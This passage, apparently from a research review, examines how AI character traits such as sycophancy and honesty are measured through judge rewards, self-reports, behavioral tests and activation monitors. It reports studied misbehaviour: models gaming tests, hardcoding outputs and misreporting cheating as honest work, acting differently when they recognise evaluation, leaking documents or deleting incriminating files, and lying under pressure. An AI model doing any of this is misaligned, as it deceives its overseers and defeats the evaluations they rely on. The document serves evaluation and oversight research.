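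S = ½ × [(change in B under the elephant judge) − (change in B under the tiger judge)]

Nonsense can carry a preference because of how a training step works. To a first approximation, one step changes S by

η × (sum of d × k over all attempts)

Here η is the size of the step, d is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for an attempt, and k is how much B rises when that attempt becomes more likely. Suppose d is .1 for one list and −.1 for another. If k is 2 for the first list and 1 for the second, the sum is (.1 × 2) − (.1 × 1) = .1, and the preference moves toward elephants. If k is the same for both lists, the sum is zero, although the judges still disagree. So for the preference to move toward elephants, the judge's preference has to affect its scores, and those scores have to favor the lists linked to that preference in the student's weights.

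When the lists contained invented words, the judges favored those whose letters overlapped with their own animal's name. They also slightly favored larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. These biases had little to do with affection for the animal. Judges whose prompt said they hated it kept largely the same number biases, and such a prompt affected the student in three of the six settings where Kim and Choi tried it. A developer therefore can't use the attitude described in a judge's prompt to predict what a student will learn.

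### How large the effect was, and when it disappeared

Kim and Choi's experiment had 48 settings, one for each combination of six pairs of animals, two students, two kinds of judge and two kinds of list. They excluded two settings because the student produced too few valid lists. They found an effect in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about 5% of the effects reported at this standard should be false alarms. All 17 effects were in the judge's direction.

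The effects were small, with S ranging from about .01 to .08 in the established settings. An S of .035 means the relative probability of the two animal names differed by about 7% between the paired students (e^(2 × .035) ≈ 1.07), and the largest S corresponds to about 18%. The students' actual answers mostly didn't change. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve settings, the choice of animal shifted toward the judge's preference in two, and neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests.

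Still, the evidence that the judge's preference caused the effect is strong. In two settings, Kim and Choi had both judges score every attempt, then split the reward into the two scores' average and their difference. Training on the average alone changed the student about as much overall but removed the shift in preference.

Across all the settings, the effect was also clearly stronger when judge and student were the same model. No setting showed an established effect when the judge was the other small model, and neither did any of 16 combinations with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, one of which belonged to the student's own model family. The preference still showed up in these judges' scores, but on different lists, so it no longer matched the student's weights. Failing to detect an effect with a different judge doesn't prove that there is none.

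This gives developers a reason to take the reward from a different model, which removes most of this hidden channel, at least in models of this size. Using a different model does much less to reduce errors in how judges read ordinary text, because models from different companies share many of those errors. For example, a judge from another company might not pass on a preference for elephants but could still reward the same empty phrases as the assistant's own model would.

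### A judge's disposition and the student's self-description

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions that matter more for assistants. They told one judge in each pair that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The researchers then measured a form of self-report by comparing how likely each student was to describe its own manner with one adjective or the other.

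Each of the twelve settings had 40 pairs of training runs, and six settings showed an established effect by the end of training. The self-description moved toward the judge's disposition in four of these and away from it in two. The largest effect, on harshness in the Qwen student, was consistent across runs, with a standardized size of .95, but it changed the choices implied by the student's probabilities by less than one percentage point.

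This is direct evidence that a judge's scores can change a model's self-description even when the reward and the questionnaire share no wording. Nobody rated the students' ordinary replies for harshness, so the result doesn't show that two methods shifted together. The two reversals are evidence against the simple explanation that the student just takes on the judge's character.

Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge before training with it. The developer collects attempts from the untrained student, has the judge score them under opposite dispositions, and computes how closely the difference in scores aligns with the student's tendencies. Of the twelve settings, the three where these aligned least never showed an effect, and the other nine all initially moved in the predicted direction. Later changes in the student could still reverse that direction, so the test predicts the early effect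 of training better than the final result.

### Character training as seen by its own teacher

Character training, unlike those experiments, trains the student to talk about itself. Maiya and colleagues used no judge reward in their version, but the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the answers that the student learned to prefer and later inferred which of two traits the student had chosen to adopt.

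Maiya and colleagues used 25,000 such inferences for each model and persona to score about 150 traits with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The trait rankings of the three student models had an average correlation of .44 before training and .87 after training on a constitution for a loving persona. Training also lowered the scores of opposite traits that the constitutions hadn't mentioned.

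Those changes are large, but some of them would appear if the teacher recognized its own way of sounding gentle. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as raters may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

They also trained a separate classifier to recognize the eleven personas from text. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model had to continue it. The classifier's F1 score (1 means no mistakes) was between .86 and .95 for the three fully trained models, and between .66 and .84 for versions that had learned from the teacher but not from their own writing about themselves. The personas were therefore recognizable without using GLM as a judge, and training on self-descriptions made them more persistent. But the classifier had learned from replies by the same trained models, so it could rely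 on any mannerism that distinguished one persona from the others.

The benchmarks that Maiya and colleagues ran to check general ability also give limited evidence on whether persona training changes the substance of a model's answers. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. Training on the "flourishing" persona, a candid assistant that tells hard truths, changed the TruthfulQA score from 45.9% to 42.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 54.7% to 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 43.9% to 44.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The drop in Qwen shows that an assistant can adopt a candid character without giving more truthful answers. It doesn't establish that the persona is dishonest, because TruthfulQA depends on knowledge as well as honesty.

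The study reports no questionnaire scores, so it can't show whether self-reports and judge ratings changed together. It used activations only to steer models for comparison, not to measure the trained traits.

### Constitution training with a judge's reward

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest to the situation of a developer who rewards a character and then checks it by other means. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two rules served as markers of training, because the original model had neither preference. Three versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules or none.

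Training had three stages. The model first learned from invented documents that described an assistant with this character. Next, it answered relevant questions with the constitution in its context, another model filtered the answers, and it trained on those that remained. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer against the constitution. On questions about the constitution, an answer received a reward of 1 if it broke no rule and was helpful, and 0 otherwise.

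Training almost completely changed the model's stated preferences. Khursheed and colleagues asked the original and trained models to choose between cheeses and between American and foreign companies, using both orders and five wordings. The original model rarely chose the listed cheese or the American company, while the trained models almost always did. The reasons the trained models gave also matched their training. A model whose constitution presented the rules as simply binding cited the constitution, while one whose constitution based the rules on loyalty to America cited American jobs and industry.

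Claude Sonnet 4.6 also classified these choices, but recognizing which of two companies an answer recommends takes little judgment, so a biased judge probably doesn't explain such a large change. The more important caveat is that the training targeted the self-reports directly. The constitution included an instruction for the model to state its preferences, and for the two versions that gave reasons, the final stage included questions about why the model follows its rules. The change came after all three stages, so it isn't an effect of the judge's reward alone.

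### Where stated character and behavior parted

Honesty was one of the five rules, and the judge could withhold the reward for any dishonest answer. Khursheed and colleagues tested honesty with MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to say something it believes to be false. The rate of lying fell during the first two stages, then rose during the final stage, when the judge was rewarding honesty, and ended near the original model's rate.

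Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the reward and scored MASK, yet lying did not appear to fall, so using the same judge for both does not guarantee a favorable result. A likely reason is that the rewarded questions were mostly ordinary requests, which may not have exerted the pressure that MASK does. Reinforcement learning may also raise the rate of lying for other reasons. When Khursheed and colleagues trained two of the trained models further on ordinary software bugs, the models' lying rates rose from 18.6% to 25.2% and from 18.2% to 22.7%.

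Harmful behavior didn't fall either. In a simulated office where the model handles email and can leak confidential documents, the original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of runs. After constitution training the figure was 9.6%, 6.5% or 3.7%, depending on the constitution, and the first two increases were statistically significant. One possible cause is that the second stage's filter removed answers that relied on gpt-oss-20b's built-in policy. In the examples Khursheed and colleagues print, the original model cites such a policy when it refuses to leak documents.

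The rule against gaming evaluations had mixed results. The trained models gamed the stated criterion less often than the original model in School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly short writing tasks such as a thank-you note graded by its number of grateful phrases. On a harder set of programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original. A judge scored the writing tasks but not the programming tasks. The writing tasks were also much closer to the training questions, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the judge.

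A judge can also mistake one trait for another. One judge, looking for subtle signs of misalignment, flagged 1% of the original model's answers and 40.5% of the answers from the model trained on loyalty to America. Most of the flagged answers, 74 of 81, had the tag "politically sensitive". After reading them, Khursheed and colleagues concluded that the judge was too strict with a model that expressed patriotic views. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the rating had poor discriminant validity, so a developer who saw only the percentages would have reported a large rise in misalignment.

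To check for judge bias, Khursheed and colleagues had different models repeat four of the main ratings, including those for leaked documents and for the reasons behind preferences. Agreement was high, with kappa values from .88 to .99, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models could still make the same errors, however, and the four ratings did not include preference choices or MASK.

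When a later phase rewarded breaking the rules, the models learned to give harmful answers and cheat on programming tests, but they mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses. A stable answer to a preference question is therefore poor evidence that the rest of a trained character is intact.

### Which parts of the joint shift are demonstrated

The claim that judge reward can move self-reports and judge ratings together, without the trait, consists of several steps. The three training experiments cover different ones:

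| Study | What trained the model | Self-report | Judge ratings of other replies | Tasks and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Choi | a judge's scores for nonsense text | small shifts, some in the opposite direction | none | none |
| Maiya and colleagues | a teacher's answers and the model's own texts | none | large shifts in adopted traits | no general gain in truthfulness |
| Khursheed and colleagues | documents, filtered answers and a judge's reward | almost complete change in preferences | less gaming in writing tasks | lying near its starting rate, harmful actions no lower |

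Kim and Choi show that a judge's scores can cause a model to describe itself differently, since removing the relevant part of the reward removed the effect in the animal version of their experiment. Khursheed and colleagues show that self-reports can change far more than behavior when training includes a judge's reward. But the preferences for cheeses and companies in their study are different traits from honesty and harmlessness, so the study doesn't show two methods disagreeing about one trait.

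The remaining steps are inferences. None of the three experiments shows a model's self-reported honesty and a judge's rating of its honesty both improving while the model becomes no more honest. They also don't vary how closely the later rater resembles the judge that gave the reward, which would directly test whether resemblance inflates the result. None of them tracked self-reports, judge ratings, behavior and a trait score from the activations through the same judge-rewarded run.

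Kim and Choi's method of isolating the judge's preference could serve as a control in such a run. A developer would train two copies of an assistant with the same prompts and the same reward for helpfulness, and add the reward for low sycophancy to only one. The developer would measure both copies with all four methods before and after training, and have people and a judge from another company also rate the replies. If the extra reward improved the self-reports and the rewarding judge's ratings but did not change the human ratings or the flip rate, both the self-reports and that judge's ratings would have failed together.

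## Behavioral tests and models that recognize them

A flip rate could reveal that self-report and judge ratings had both failed, because a program counts the flips. Suppose training has taught an assistant to open with "I see this differently" and then adopt the user's wrong answer. The questionnaire and the judge's rating may both miss this, but the program counts a flip regardless of the opening. The flip rate then stays high while the other two scores improve, which gives the developer a reason to look more closely.

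### Counting an outcome or judging it

A behavioral test offers this protection only if its score doesn't depend on a judge's impression. Suppose an assistant answers 150 questions correctly and drops 45 of those answers under pushback, objecting politely before giving in on 30 of them. A program that counts the dropped answers reports a flip rate of 30%. A judge that mistakes the polite objections for firmness counts only 15 capitulations, or 10%. A developer might call both figures behavioral, but the 10% contains the same error as an ordinary judge rating of candor.

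Developers still use judges in large behavioral tests because no program can recognize most of what they want to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports about 3,200 automated investigations, two for each of some 1,600 starting instructions. One resulting score measures sycophancy, defined as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. That definition covers flattery, which a flip rate misses, but applying it takes judgment. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators of an earlier Claude model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

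Programs also make mistakes, but different ones from a judge's. A program that checks only whether an assistant keeps its answer will count it as firm even if it assures the user that the wrong answer is equally valid. In a programming task, a program can detect whether the model tampered with the test file by comparing the file before and after the model's work, but this check misses a solution that leaves the file alone and hardcodes the outputs the tests expect. These errors have little to do with how candid a reply sounds, so they are unlikely to match a judge's errors unless training has targeted both scores.

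A model's account of its own work can also mislead a human reader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative investigation of Claude Fable 5.2 in which graders marked solutions as cheating that the model described as honest. At first peralice suspected bugs in the graders, but the code contained different numbers from those in the model's description. Someone who scored only the description would have wrongly judged the solutions honest, as would someone who asked the model whether it had cheated.

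### How recognition can move several scores at once

Counting doesn't help if the assistant behaves differently because it recognizes the test. The program's count is then correct for the test but doesn't reflect how the assistant behaves with real users. A questionnaire is plainly a test, and a scripted conversation or an objection without evidence may look like one. An assistant that gives the approved response whenever it suspects a test can therefore improve its self-report, judge rating and flip rate together.

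A simple mixture shows how large the effect can be. Let r be the share of test conversations that the assistant recognizes as tests:

flip rate in the test = r × (flip rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − r) × (flip rate when it doesn't)

Suppose the assistant flips 10% of the time when it recognizes a test and 30% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 2% of tests, the measured flip rate is 29.6%. If training raises that share to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 14%. If the assistant mistakes real users for testers in 5% of conversations, it still flips 29% of the time with real users.

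Training can raise r unintentionally. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement-learning run. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. In a September 2025 study, the two organizations trained OpenAI's model o3 specifically against covert actions. Longterm Wiki reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% and awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both rates describe the same tests, the 2.2-point rise in awareness could directly account for at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. This is reassuring only if the awareness figure captures most of the cases in which the model recognizes a test.

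Hints about oversight affect even choices that a program can count. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas with two options, a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy, and a cue about whether anyone might monitor the answer. Averaged over 32 values, compliance with the rule differed between the two cues by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. In another experiment, peralice added one sentence to a task that invites cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's went from 57% to 53%. The models were told about the oversight in both experiments, so the results show how models react to such information but not how often they work it out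 for themselves.

Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's score, because the model may guess wrongly what the test is for. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI. They tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymized records of Codex, the company's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones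 only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

This matters for sycophancy because an assistant might take a user's objection as a test of either its firmness or its willingness to accept correction. The "good" answer to a questionnaire item about flattery is much easier to guess. An assistant that tries to please its testers could therefore describe itself as independent but still abandon correct answers, and the two methods would disagree. Both methods fail when the assistant correctly guesses the purpose of each test. Putting the questionnaire in the same conversation as the behavioral test reveals that purpose, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that doing so changed how much models conformed.

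### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure evaluation awareness. Researchers can ask the model whether it is in a test, look for spontaneous mentions of a test in its written reasoning, or read its activations.

The results for recent Claude models depend heavily on the choice. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Anthropic publishes the institute's findings on Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes Anthropic's reporting, quotes the company's internal scores. To produce those scores, an investigator examines the activations behind a transcript, and a judge decides whether recognizing a test shaped a substantive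 choice by the model.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test when asked afterwards | Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Opus 4.6: 45.5% |
| Mentions a test spontaneously | Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Distinguishes real transcripts from imitations, in pairs | Opus 4.7: 72% | Opus 5: 95% |
| Internal signs of recognition linked to a choice | Opus 5: 32% of transcripts | Mythos 5.2: 43% of transcripts |

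A developer who read only the reasoning of Opus 4.6 would have concluded that test awareness was disappearing, although the model had become far better at identifying tests when asked. Asking also has a weakness, because the question may prompt the model to recognize a test that it hadn't recognized while working. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

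A model's activations might reveal that it recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so, but the evidence is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In all six open models they studied, projections onto this direction at the best layer separated real chats from test questions better than chance. The AUROC, the probability that the projections rank a random real chat and a random test question in the right order, exceeded .7. But real chats and test questions also differ in topic and style, so separating them doesn't establish that the model concludes it is being tested.

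Heidari and colleagues then had a judge score how clearly each model's output showed awareness. At least 93.9% of outputs from every model scored zero, and the correlation between this score and the projection was at most .19 in absolute value. With so few nonzero scores, any correlation would be low, but in four of the six models the best correlation was also no better than those from random directions. Pushing the activations toward the evaluation side did raise the judge's score in most of the models tested this way, so the direction can influence what a model writes even though it doesn't predict when the model will show awareness.

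Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention this in its reasoning. This gave them a label to check internal methods against. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 14.8% of answers to real chats. None of the internal methods they tried, including ten directions, reliably predicted the sign. The label may be imperfect, since the model seems to react more to exam-like questions than to safety tests. Even so, developers can't yet treat the absence of an internal signal as proof that a model believed a test was real use.

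An example from the Opus 5 card suggests that a model's written reasoning can leave out thoughts about being graded. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. A tool that translates activations into text produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The translation comes from another model and could be wrong, so the example is worth following up but does not count as a measurement.

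### What happens when developers suppress recognition

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an experiment on whether recognition changes the model's behavior. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent a test or something unreal. They found ten with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into patterns people can label, such as "fake or suspicious content". They found the other four by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that described a test and one that described an ordinary conversation. While the model worked, the researchers pushed its activations away from one direction at a time and watched for misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence.

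| Test | Stated awareness | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 scenarios of sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Scenarios of financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

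In the first set of scenarios, ten random directions of the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the increase isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. The 8–9% is the highest result among many directions, most of which produced 0–5%, so luck may have inflated it somewhat. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that awareness probably explains part of the improvement during training and that another part is independent of it.

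These results could occur without the model scheming to deceive its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. The directions might also capture ethics as well as test recognition, or the intervention might damage the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files in the course of its routine tasks, without the deliberation it usually shows before misbehaving.

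Apollo Research couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates (Fortune, 2025). In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi replies that the model also improved in situations it could not have told apart from real use. This is a good argument that awareness isn't the whole explanation, but it leaves open how much of the improvement in the recognizable tests was real.

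Later models show no steady trend. According to AllThings.How, suppressing awareness in Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behavior more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic did not fully resolve the finding before release. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests more often than prior models did, with only modest effects on behavior. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size for Mythos 5.2. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was that the model often recognized the scenarios and the company didn't trust its behavior there to be representative.

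Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on all three tests, but suppression changed its behavior in only two of them, which nobody could have predicted from the scores alone. The altered model's scores don't estimate what real users will encounter, because nobody deploys the model with its activations altered. A developer can learn from them that a good score depends partly on the model recognizing the test, but not how much worse the model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

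### Realistic tasks and records of actual use

An obvious way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI does this by replaying conversations from actual use, with a new model writing the next response in place of the old one. It analyzed about 1.3 million of these conversations, after removing identifying details, and looked for 20 kinds of undesired behavior. In a study of GPT-5.4, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* compares the forecasts with the model's behavior after release. When the rate of a behavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging test prompts. The replays were also much closer to real use than ordinary tests were on measures of evaluation awareness.

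This is strong evidence for using realistic material, because the forecasts were checked against an outcome outside the test. But predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting the rate, and the 92% covers only behaviors whose rates changed substantially. The approach also works less well when the model uses tools, because the developer has to simulate the tools' responses. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation. Newer models may also recognize a test setting that convinced earlier ones.

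The AISI found the same limit when it tested Opus 5. It used new methods to make its scenarios more realistic, and the model mentioned a test without being prompted in only 9.8% of them. But when asked to compare a test transcript with a real one, it still identified the real one 95% of the time. The AISI therefore doesn't claim that good performance in its tests represents behavior in deployment.

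Random samples of conversations can also miss rare behavior. If an assistant does something dangerous on average once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that developers still need artificial stress tests for such cases, but these are the tests models recognize most easily. Researchers outside a company usually have no access to its records. They can use WildChat, a public collection of chats that users volunteered, but OpenAI points out that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private ones.

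Realistic tests of sycophancy also need a judge again, because most users who argue with an assistant are arguing about plans, relationships or opinions. These disputes have no established right answers, so a program can't count how often the model abandons one. A developer could select the replayed conversations in which a user disputes a checkable fact, have people establish the right answers, and count how often the new model abandons them. This test would be realistic and need no judge, but its sample would be smaller and cover only factual disputes.

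## Internal measures and their dependence on judge labels

An internal measure can score any conversation without anyone rating the reply, including disputes about plans or relationships, where a program can't count abandoned answers. But researchers usually need a judge's labels to build the measure, so a judge's mistaken idea of sycophancy can affect the activation score of a conversation the judge has never read.

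### How researchers build a persona vector

A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations under prompts that bring out a trait and under prompts that suppress it. In the method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, a judge filters the answers before researchers compute the means. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts this step. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for whether it shows what the prompt asked for and once for coherence, and researchers discard answers that miss the threshold on either score.

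Someone's idea of the trait enters an internal measure at several points. The written description has the most influence, because software often generates everything else from it. In *PERSONA* (2026), an automated process turns one trait description into the prompts, the questions and the scoring rubric. If the description treats sycophancy as a kind of warmth, all three will probably do the same.

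The prompts, usually written by another language model, then determine what the trait looks like in practice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 240 traits, using a frontier model to write five pairs of prompts for each. The judge's scores determine which answers count as examples. *Persona Matters* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and kept only answers that scored at least 50 for both trait and coherence. Apart from choosing a layer, the remaining steps are arithmetic and do not correct earlier mistakes.

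Suppose one activation in a toy network tracks giving in to the user and another tracks praise. The prompts ask for flattery and the judge keeps only answers that contain it, so the sycophantic answers average (2, 2) and the others average (0, 0). The difference between these averages, v = (2, 2), mixes giving in with praise. An assistant with activations (2, 2) has a projection onto v of 8/√8 ≈ 2.8. If training removes the praise but the assistant still gives in as much as before, its activations become (2, 0) and the projection falls to 4/√8 ≈ 1.4. A judge that also looks for flattery would rate the assistant as less sycophantic too.

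### How much the judge and the prompts change the direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For each of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor), the two judges' vectors had a cosine similarity of at least .93. This suggests that the vectors don't depend much on the quirks of a single judge, but it doesn't rule out errors that both judges share, and language models share many errors.

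The form of the prompts mattered more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built separate vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were all below .5, so the vectors were more than 60 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the three vectors have something in common. All three also worked for steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model writes. But they brought out different kinds of evil. For example, sadism became very rare when the researchers used the dialogue vector.

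A sycophancy vector can be one-sided in the same way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked the sycophantic answers for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's premise. Emotional validation was rare, perhaps partly because the prompts gave little occasion for it. A projection onto this vector might therefore miss sycophancy in an assistant that mainly validates users' feelings.

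They also compared the judge with two people, who each agreed with it on 91% of the answer pairs they saw. On sycophancy, the figures were 90% and 93%, from 30 pairs each. However, every pair combined an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. The check therefore doesn't cover answers near the filter's cutoff of 50, where the label depends most on how a judge interprets the trait.

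The recipe also fails if the model refuses to display the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tried to map 53 traits in two open models, but one of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil answers, which left the trait-expressing group empty. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant still brought out the trait when the researchers applied it to the original model. Safety training can therefore make a trait impossible to measure by the standard recipe even though the model still has the capacity for it. The researchers also used gpt-oss-20b to judge both models, including itself. They compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's for only three traits, on a third model.

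### A more stable score with the judge at both ends

A projection has no natural unit, so a developer can't compare a projection of 1.5 with a questionnaire score. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes an interpolation method that yields a score from 0 to 100. The model answers questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, a prompt that discourages it and a neutral prompt. A judge scores the answers from the first two prompts but not those from the neutral one.

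The method then computes how far the neutral activations lie along the line from the discouraged to the promoted ones:

w = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p)

Here v_p is the mean activation under the promoting prompt minus the mean under the discouraging prompt, and v_n is the neutral mean minus the discouraged mean. Ma and colleagues limit w to values between 0 and 1, and use it to interpolate between the judge's average scores:

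score = s_neg + w × (s_pos − s_neg)

Suppose the mean activations are (0, 1) when the prompt discourages the trait, (2, 1) when it promotes the trait and (0.6, 1.5) when it is neutral. Then v_p = (2, 0), v_n = (0.6, 0.5) and w = 1.2/4 = 0.3. If the judge gives the discouraged answers 10 points and the promoted answers 90, the score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34. If the judge gave the discouraged answers 20 points instead, the score would rise to 41 with no change in the activations. The judge affects a plain projection only through the direction, but it also sets the two ends of the scale for this score.

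To test stability, Ma and colleagues measured the Big Five personality traits with ten versions of each method and compared the spread of the results. The table shows two of their cases, as a mean and standard deviation, and the average standard deviation over five traits in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Extraversion, Qwen | Neuroticism, Llama | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 8.6 |
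| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Judge rating of open answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Interpolation | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 32.1 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |

The interpolation varied far less than the questionnaires, even though its ten versions used different questions and the questionnaire versions only reworded the same items. This may be partly because a model told to be outgoing acts that way whatever the question, which keeps the ends of the scale steady.

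In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish validity, because the methods disagree about the traits. Llama's neuroticism score is 12 when the judge rates its open answers and 32 when it is interpolated, even though both scores rely on the same judge. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores can reflect the judge's preferences and that neutral behavior may not lie on the line between the two extremes. They claim only that their scores vary less.

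### Detecting misalignment during fine-tuning

A better test of validity is whether activations predict something outside the measure. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) attempts to predict emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

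The researchers computed seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, before fine-tuning. They used activations from the end of each prompt, before any reply, so there were no answers for a judge to sort. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and recorded how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model then converted the seven changes into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if this prediction exceeded 6%, and a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) counted as dangerous if its actual rate did.

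Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three training datasets that they had not used to fit it. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single persona vector for evil missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and raised 64 false alarms (25.5%). The choice of traits also mattered, since seven directions for qualities such as humor and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

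Any fine-tuning moves the activations, so Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. Some of the harmless runs also moved the activations far, but the monitor still distinguished the two conditions. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

The monitor mostly detects misalignment rather than forecasting it. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the actual misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its accuracy also depended on fitting it to the particular model. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16.4% of them after refitting. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. All the runs trained models on example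 answers, so it is unknown whether the monitor would work during reinforcement learning with a judge reward.

GPT-4o rated the answers used both to fit and to test the monitor, so the low error rates show that activations can predict GPT-4o's verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same answers and agreed with GPT-4o on whether each of the 36 test runs was dangerous or safe. The low error rates are therefore unlikely to be explained by a quirk of GPT-4o, though the two judges could share an error.

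### Holding a persona out of training

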